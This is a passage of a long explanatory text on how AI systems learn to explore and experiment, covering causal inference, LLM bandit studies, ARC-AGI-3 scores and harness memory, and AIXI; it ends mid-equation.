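If the records leave out severity, a model that learns from them will predict a 59 percent chance of recovery for treated patients and 78 percent for untreated ones. These are the right predictions for more patients from the same hospital, and they give the lowest possible log loss. They are the wrong figures for deciding whom to treat. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the notation "do" for an action that sets a variable from outside. If $s$ stands for severity, and nothing else affects both treatment and recovery, then

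$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treat})) = \sum_s P(s)\, P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treat}, s) .$$

Half the patients are severely ill, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 95 = 72.5$ percent. Treating no one would give $0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 90 = 60$ percent. The treatment raises the recovery rate by 12.5 percentage points, even though the recovery rate in the raw records is 19 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

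A learner that knows each patient's severity can do this calculation without an experiment. Without that information, more records of the same kind would only make the misleading figures more precise, and a larger model trained on them would have the same problem. An experimenter can solve it by tossing a coin to decide who gets the treatment, because every patient, severe or mild, is then equally likely to end up in either group. The experiment still has to be large enough, because with 100 patients in each group, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference by six or seven points.

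### LeCun's case against text alone

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that current AI lacks the ability to choose its own training data. Yann LeCun is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. The paper lists several doubts about building ever larger models of text:

- Good text is running out.
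- A system that never interacts with its environment cannot learn things that no human knows yet.
- Language is a poor basis for reasoning about space and the physical world.
- The models do not go on learning after release.

FunSearch used programs written by a language model to find a cap set that no human had known. But it also relied on an automatic checker, which gave it feedback from outside the model's training text. This supports the claim that interaction matters, and shows that a model trained on text can contribute a great deal to new knowledge once it has such feedback.

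LeCun objects to relying on text, but he accepts prediction as a way to learn. V-JEPA, a video model that the paper presents as a promising approach, also learns by predicting. It predicts an abstract description of what happens in a video instead of every pixel. According to the paper, this helps it model physics better and transfer quickly to robots. LeCun and the people who expect intelligence to come from language models therefore agree that prediction is useful, but they disagree about what a system should predict and what else it needs.

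### Two ways of learning and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two kinds, System A and System B. System A learns from observation. For example, six-month-old babies can tell apart both individual monkey faces and individual human faces, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces because those are the faces they see. Pretraining on text also belongs to System A. This kind of learning works well with large amounts of data, but it has no way to decide which data to get next and has difficulty separating causes from correlations.

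System B learns from action. Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over until something works, not by copying adults. Reinforcement learning is a form of System B learning. It can discover new solutions, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts and a clearly defined reward.

Each system can help the other. A model of what usually happens lets a learner plan instead of trying actions blindly, and the model's prediction errors can show what is worth exploring, unless they come from noise. Acting, in turn, gives the learner better data to observe, as when a baby turns its head towards a voice.

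A learner needs a controller to decide when to watch, when to act and what to learn from, which the paper calls System M. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and use them to direct data between the two systems and a memory. Babies seem to have such a controller, since they pay most attention to visual sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex. A child copying a skill also has to switch repeatedly between watching someone else do it and trying it.

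In current AI, according to Dupoux and colleagues, engineers do the controller's work. They collect and filter the data, decide when pretraining ends and reinforcement learning begins, design the rewards, check the results and start again if something goes wrong. This accurately describes how companies train language models, but it describes less completely how people use them, because a model with access to tools can decide whether to search the web, run a program or ask the user a question. Those decisions affect only in-context learning. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models can learn to switch between quick answers and longer searches, and they treat this as one fragment of a controller.

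The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments. Nobody has built the full system, so there is no evidence yet that it would learn faster or more reliably than existing ones. Building it would be difficult because each part depends on the others. The paper suggests imitating evolution with two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent would learn throughout a simulated lifetime under a fixed controller. The outer loop would then adjust the controller and the agent's starting state, and the process would repeat. Each lifetime would give the outer loop only one data point, so collecting a million data points from lifetimes of a million steps each would take a trillion steps.

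Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning across many subjects is probably decades away. They propose testing progress by comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does. The most direct challenge to their broader claim comes from experiments in which a system learned from observation alone how to experiment.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

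Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data can never get beyond correlations, whatever it optimises, and the hospital example seems to support him. But text also includes laboratory reports, accounts of how programmers found a bug, and other descriptions of people intervening and seeing what happened. The results of a randomised trial are still evidence about cause and effect for a reader who didn't run it.

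In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn from such records how to run its own experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections and their strengths differed from world to world. An agent had five steps to set variables to high or low values and observe the effects. It was then told to make one particular variable as large as possible.

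During training, the agent took no actions of its own. It learned only from recordings of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out the connections and then took the best action. Training raised the probability that the agent assigned to the expert's next action, much as pretraining raises the probability that a language model assigns to the next token.

The researchers also made sure that D never affected E in the recorded training worlds, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because another variable influenced both. In the test worlds, D was the main influence on E. The agent carried out its experiments, found the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward, which it could not have done if it had only memorised which variables usually matter. Its choices matched the best ones significantly more often than those of four simpler strategies,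 two of which relied on correlations.

In a control test, agents could only watch the variables change on their own before choosing an action. They did better than they would have with no information, but much worse than agents that could intervene. The experiment therefore supports the argument for intervention, but it also shows that an agent can learn how to intervene from someone else's records.

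The agents could also adapt their experiments to some extent. In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five were relevant. The agents learned to test only those five, even when the combination was new to them. The agents needed varied training data to do well on new worlds. The main experiment trained them on 1,277 different patterns of connection. Agents trained on 428 patterns did less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

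Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a model that had learned only by predicting text. In a written game with three objects, the player had to discover whether an object brought a reward for having a unique colour, shape or texture. The player could change one feature of an object and see whether choosing that object brought a reward. After seeing four example games in which the answer was always one of two features, such as colour or shape, the model was able to play a new game in which the answer was the third.

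This worked only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, such as a remark that the player was being rewarded for a unique shape. Explanations may be one reason text is a better source of causal knowledge than raw records. In a related experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards alone which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unique shape when a different object was unique in each feature.

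These results show that passive training can produce a system that experiments successfully, but they are much weaker evidence that such a system can decide which experiments are worth doing. The researchers had designed the expert's routine, which was mostly a fixed sequence, to reveal the connections. Chinchilla did much worse in some tests when the expert in its examples stopped experimenting as soon as its results revealed the answer. The researchers had also chosen the best of ten sets of examples for each test.

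Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds in their experiments were small, had no causal loops, and gave the agents few possible actions. They say they do not consider passive learning as good as active learning, and they expect training with real interaction to produce more robust strategies.

### Choices with unknown payoffs

Exploring can mean giving up reward now to get more later, as in Legg and Hutter's comparison of two agents. Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and learns about an option only by choosing it.

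A standard algorithm, UCB1, gives every option a bonus for being unfamiliar. After $t$ choices, it picks the option with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average payoff of option $a$ so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has chosen it. Suppose that after 20 choices, one option has paid 0.6 on average over 15 attempts, and another has paid 0.5 over 5 attempts. Their values are about 1.23 and 1.59, so the algorithm tries the less familiar option.

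Early language models were poor at such problems unless told to explore. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025). GPT-4 did best, and it did better when the instructions mentioned "finding out" which option was best than when they only mentioned choosing it. It was competitive with standard algorithms when the chances of a payoff differed by at least 0.4, but struggled with a difference of 0.2. The smaller difference is also statistically harder to detect, since telling 0.6 from 0.4 with reasonable confidence takes about 50 attempts at each option, compared with about 11 for 0.7 and 0.3.

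Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately, with models up to GPT-5.2. To test exploitation (using existing knowledge), they gave each model a list of past payoffs and asked for the best option. With five options and no other information, GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed.

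The models did worse when the payoffs also depended on circumstances, such as two numbers on a screen. Every model tested was less accurate than linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the data. The models were also less accurate than regression in a puzzle about objects in a room, even though the payoffs there did not follow a straight line and regression was right only about 70 percent of the time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 on a small numerical puzzle once it could write and run its own programs. But one such experiment took more than six hours and cost about $70, compared with under five minutes and a few dollars without the programs.

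Harris and Slivkins used language models to suggest options to explore when there were too many to test. One task was to find a suitable title for the summary of a research paper. A language model proposed a shortlist of sensible titles, and a standard bandit algorithm tested them. This worked much better than the alternatives without a language model. Knowledge from pretraining helps here because it rules out most of the useless options before the first attempt.

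### When names mislead

The same knowledge can also stop a model from exploring. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, and varied only the options' names between games. In some games the best option was named "Highest" and the worst "Lowest". In others they swapped these names, and in a third version the names were random strings of letters and digits.

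The table shows regret, which is the payoff a player loses by not always choosing the best option, as a share of the largest possible loss. A regret of 0 means the player always chose the best option, and 1 means it always chose the worst. In these games, each option paid the same amount every time.

| Player | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
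| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random names, two of the three models did about as well as UCB1, which ignores names. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo lost most of the reward they could have lost, because they kept choosing the option called "Highest" and rarely tried the others. OLMo's regret with these names was 1.00 when the task was to recommend clothes.

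Relying on the names at first is reasonable, since an option called "Highest" usually is the highest, but it is a mistake to keep relying on a name when trying another option once would show that it is wrong. The models explored much more when the payoffs were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues think the models compare each payoff with a range learned from their training text, so they accept 25 but not −75. The study used relatively small models, ran only ten games for each condition, and had no human comparison. People might be misled by some of the same names.

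### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

In ordinary bandit problems, each choice serves both to earn and to learn, so it is hard to tell why a player fails. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated earning from learning and compared models with people. Their game has four buttons. One lights up red 90 percent of the time, and each of the others 50 percent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with no reward, and up to three buttons may be covered in each round. The player then has to name the 90 percent button.

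At the start, the learner has 2 bits of uncertainty, and by the formula for noisy answers, one press is expected to remove only about 0.10 bits. Later, testing the leading candidate is more informative than testing the others. If one button has a 60 percent chance of being special and the others share the rest equally, pressing the leading button gains about 0.15 bits on average, and pressing one of the others gains about 0.06. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best strategy for this game is always to press the most probable button available. Even a perfect player would name the right button only 67.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

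The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right using the evidence the player had collected. The loss from poor sampling is the gap between 67.8 percent and this rate, and the loss from poor inference is the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate.

| Player | Success rate | Loss from sampling (points) | Loss from inference (points) |
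|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player | 67.8% | 0 | 0 |
| People | about 61% | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning, average | about 60% | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The 46 human volunteers played 100 games each. The best models, such as GPT-5 mini, succeeded about as often, but for different reasons. People chose their evidence almost perfectly but made more mistakes than the models in interpreting it. Every model chose worse evidence than people did, as measured by sampling loss, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

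Longer reasoning mainly improved the models' conclusions. Across eight models, it cut the loss from inference by an average of 10.9 points and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, even late in a 15-round game, GPT-5 was hardly more likely to press the special button than if it had chosen at random. With extended reasoning, that probability rose to 61 percent, and the probability that its final answer was right rose from 52 to 80 percent.

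Lack of effort does not easily explain the weak sampling. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when deciding what to press, but only 2,000 to 5,000 when deciding on its answer. The models sometimes chose covered buttons, which people could not do in their version of the game. But when the researchers excluded those games, extended reasoning still helped inference far more than sampling. The human figures may somewhat overstate how well people usually do, because the volunteers were taking part in a live competition.

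Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a family of language models fine-tuned on records of people's choices in psychology experiments. These models performed close to chance, no better than similar models without that training. The agents of Lampinen and colleagues did learn to experiment well by imitation, but they imitated an expert playing the same kind of game they were tested on.

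## How AI systems fare at exploring unfamiliar games

The players in the four-button game knew the rules and what they had to find out. People often explore with less information, such as when they open an unfamiliar program and press a few buttons to see what happens. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts AI systems in a similar position with 135 small video games that have no instructions or stated goal. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, and the test builds on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

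ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 used static puzzles, in which the solver worked out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applied it to a new grid. Scores rose fast. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, 20 months after ARC-AGI-2 came out.

### A game without instructions

In the new test, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

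ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82. The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. Nobody tells the player that the picture is a target. To win, the player has to work out that they must turn the container the right way before dipping it, so that the result matches the picture.

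Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry and solid objects. To check that two games differed, they tested whether one program that solved both could be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

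ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 secret. It uses 55 of these to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak, and reserves the rest for its competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

### The human baseline and the score

Ten members of the public attempted each candidate game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 percent of the games because at least two people solved each one, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

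For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one (the third of four or five, for instance) as the baseline. If that person needed $h$ actions and the AI system needed $a$, the system's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2 .$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* limits the score for a level to 115 percent, so that one lucky trick cannot dominate the result. (The printed formula squares the limit, which would allow 132 percent.)

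Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 0.15,$$

or 15 percent. However efficiently it played the first three levels, it could not get more than 6/15, or 40 percent. The overall score is the average over all the games.

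Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason between moves for any length of time without lowering its score. But ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing at that point would earn only 4 percent for the level, so the paper describes the effect of stopping as negligible. However, a stopped model also loses its chance at later levels, which carry more weight.

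### Eight months of scores

When the test launched, the best commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent according to the April 2026 version of the paper. ARC Prize then measured 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5 percent, and that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

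It took less time than that. The table combines figures from OpenAI, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's list of results.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |
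| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize lists one score for each of the later models without naming the harness, so it is unclear which of Astra's two scores is comparable.

Smaller models still score low on ARC-AGI-3, even when they do well on the earlier tests. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.81 percent on the same tests. Working out a rule from examples someone else chose seems to be a different skill from finding the rule by acting, although limits on what these models could remember may account for some of the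 gap.

ARC Prize also runs a competition for open-source systems. In a preview in the summer of 2025, the winning system scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, and it tried as many actions as possible, relying on chance to win. The 2026 competition offers $700,000 to the first eligible entry that scores 100 percent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

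The Duck, an entry by a team called Tufa Labs, was leading at the first deadline, in June. The entry uses a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem and writes Python code to investigate it. ARC Prize reports that the model played worse with tools the team built by hand than when it improvised. ARC Prize has scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026.

### What the early models got wrong

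ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games to find out why the spring scores were so low. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding programs to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

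The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its guess that the object in the middle of the screen "might be the ball". The bandit players that kept choosing an option because of its name made a similar mistake. In both cases, the model formed a theory from its pretraining knowledge and acted on it instead of learning how the actual game worked.

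A high score on an early level is weak evidence that a model has understood the game. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistaken belief.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but went on considering others and did not turn it into a plan. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because it did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize had to use a separate run that prompted it to explain itself. OpenAI's later findings suggest another reason why a model might keep starting over.

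### What a model can remember between moves

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which could finish a Pokémon game, scored badly on simple puzzles. It found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but it had to work the game out again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 screens. A model that discovered a rule on its fifth move could have lost the evidence for it by its sixtieth move.

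OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarised the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. The model then scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's headline compared this 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose official score comes from the harder secret games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on those. If the two settings had helped as much there, it would have scored about 22 percent.

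Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point about the settings. In his reply, which The Decoder quotes, he ruled out any harness built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings that every customer can use are acceptable, even if companies use different ones, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and summarises long records. The table shows Astra's score and approximate total cost on the 55 semi-private games (the secret games used to test commercial models) for each amount of reasoning ARC Prize allowed.

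| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The model is the same with both harnesses, so the gap comes from what it could remember. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score with the better memory, but mattered a great deal when the model had only its notes. This fits OpenAI's account, since a model that has to reconstruct the game at every move needs more reasoning. The last row suggests that preserving private reasoning explains only part of the gap. A model with its reasoning turned off should have few private thoughts to preserve, yet it still gained more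 than 60 points, perhaps because it kept a better record of the game itself.

Astra must also have been better than GPT-5.6 Sol at using what it remembered, because Sol used retained reasoning and compaction too but reached only 38.3 percent on easier games.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. But the Provider Adapter harness is closer to how customers use these models, and to how people played the games, since the human testers did not forget their thoughts after each move. With both harnesses, Astra's weights stay fixed, so it learns about a game only in context, and that learning lasts only as long as the harness keeps the record.

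### Did Astra learn efficiently?

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected a model that solved the games to need far more exploration than a person, but it now finds that once leading models have learned how a game works, they usually play about as efficiently as people.

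Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. They use a shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. For example, one note lists three changes to make in order: extend one coloured part, shorten another, then shorten the first.

In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs through a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra was testing and extending its own account of the rules, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had largely failed to do. The human testers had no such tools, so this experiment measures Astra and its programs together.

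The action count is a fair measure of how much experience a player needs within a game, but it includes both the actions used to find out the rules and those used to carry out a plan. A model that explores less well than people could therefore make up for it with better planning. The button game separated the choice of evidence from its interpretation, but ARC-AGI-3's official score doesn't separate exploring from planning.

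The count also leaves out computation. The best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Astra therefore cost roughly 19 to 27 times as much as a person, although it needed fewer moves. Prices for computation can fall quickly, so the current cost is a poor guide to what such systems will be able to do in a year or two.

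### Practice on similar games

Chollet's formula divides skill by both a system's prior knowledge and its experience of the task. A person who had played thousands of such puzzle games might also need few actions in a new one. The number of actions would then reflect how well earlier practice carried over, and would be weaker evidence of an ability to learn something truly new.

ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its older tests. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few new ones would be very different from those in training. As evidence, the paper cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The model received only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI, but it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

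The secret games of ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to prepare a system for the test, because developers don't know which mechanics to practise. Early experiments with harnesses suggest that narrow preparation does not help much on other games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with access to three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of another public game, up from zero without the harness. On yet another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

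High scores on the public games can come from sources other than a system's own exploration. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness with as much human knowledge as possible built into it, which scored 95.3 percent, and an adapted version of the general agent program OpenClaw, which scored 5.2 percent. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 percent by learning from manuals that the first agent had written. Because those manuals contained the results of the first agent's exploration, Gemini's score is evidence that it can follow a good manual but hardly any evidence that it could have explored the games and written one itself.

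Astra had no manual for the secret games, so its official score does not have this weakness. But ARC Prize can only discount special preparation "to the extent possible", and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of a commercial model. OpenAI may have trained Astra on many kinds of invented games, either to prepare it for this test or to teach it to explore in general. Teaching it to explore in general would be real progress, but the scores alone do not show which purpose the training served. A better check would be to test the same models, without further training, on a kind of game that did not exist when their training ended.

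The results rule out simple memorisation of the test, unless the secret games leaked. They also weaken the claim that models trained largely by prediction cannot explore. Astra acted in unfamiliar games, learned how they worked and used what it learned, with less experience of each game than most people needed.

### Small worlds with fixed rules

The games are much easier to explore than most real situations because the same action in the same position always has the same effect. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that a button always opens a certain door or never does. By pressing it once, the player learns which is true and gains 1 bit of information. If the button instead worked either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, the player would gain only about 0.03 bits from one press. Someone testing a drug or an advertisement usually faces the second kind of uncertainty.

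Mistakes in games also do little harm. Many games let the player undo a move, and a wrong move loses only a few points. But a new employee wondering what a button does in the company's payment system has to consider what happens if the guess is wrong.

The goal is also fixed. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but its standard instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to discover what the game's designer decided would count as winning, which is harder than following an instruction but easier than deciding what is worth doing.

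OpenAI's claim that AGI may have arrived with Astra goes further than ARC Prize's conclusion. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It explains that the games have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals, which do not represent the complexity of the real world. Chollet reviewed the statement before ARC Prize published it.

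ARC Prize already had this reservation when models still scored close to zero. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, said at the time in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as nobody had solved it, people could be very confident that AGI had not. People can no longer make that second argument, so anyone who doubts that current systems are generally intelligent now has to point to some other task that people can learn and the systems cannot.

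## How a predictor becomes an autonomous agent

A predictor on its own has neither a goal nor a way to act. When a model played ARC-AGI-3, its instructions set the goal of winning and a harness carried out its moves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Someone who would pay 2 euros to avoid carrying an umbrella and 10 euros to avoid getting wet should take one, because leaving it at home costs 3 euros on average. Someone who would pay the same 2 euros to avoid carrying it but only 5 euros to stay dry should leave it at home, at an average cost of 1.50 euros. Both people can trust the same forecast, and a more accurate one would not show how much either of them values staying dry.

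An agent needs a goal for ranking possible outcomes and a way to compare actions by their likely outcomes. It also needs a loop in which it acts, observes the result and chooses again.

### Adding planning to an ideal predictor

AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, joins these parts to a perfect predictor. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

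$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life. $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

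1. The last sum covers every program that fits the agent's whole history and would respond to its planned actions with a particular future. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.
2. The square brackets add up the rewards in that future.
3. The other sums average over the possible observations and rewards, and each "max" picks the best action for what the agent would know by then.
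4. The "arg max" returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

Only the first of these steps is prediction, and a small example shows how much the others add. Suppose just two programs still fit the agent's history. In the 10-bit program, button B never gives a reward. In the 12-bit one, B always gives a reward of 1. Button A gives 0.5 in both. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent estimates a 20 percent chance that B will give a reward.

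With one round left, B brings 0.2 on average, so the agent presses A. With ten rounds left, it can try B once and then stick with the better button. That brings $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 9 \times 0.5 = 5.6$ on average, against 5 for pressing A every time. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the best action changes once more than four rounds remain. AIXI explores here without a bonus for novelty. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI also stops exploring once it is certain enough about the environment.

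Acting is harder than predicting, even for an ideal agent. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an environment in which only one action is correct. If that action is a 20-bit code, an agent may need about a million attempts to find it. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 28 mistakes on a sequence generated by a 20-bit program. The predictor needs fewer attempts because it sees the right answer after every mistake, while the agent learns only that the code it tried was wrong.

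Hutter's other example has two doors. One leads to a reward in every later cycle and the other to none, and the agent cannot find out which is which before choosing. No agent can do well both in this world and in one where the doors are swapped. AIXI is therefore optimal only on average over all environments.

Nobody can run AIXI, because its predictor is uncomputable. Researchers have built a rough approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, suggest that pretraining a large model on varied data approximates AIXI's predictor, and that developers could add planning and decision-making on top. They consider it an open question how far today's harnesses and reinforcement learning already do this, and describe their theoretical arguments as neither complete nor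 conclusive.

### Imitating people who act

The simplest way to get actions from a predictor is to train it on records of someone acting, then carry out whatever it predicts that person would do next. The goal is implicit in the records. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned to experiment this way.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that can arise when the person in the records knew something the model does not. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The records show an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but they don't show how the expert knew.

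A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. This is correct for the expert. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. It then treats the choice as the expert's and predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

The hidden location is a confounder, since it affects both the expert's choice and the result. If $\theta$ is the location, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards, the mistaken and correct ways to update are

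$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

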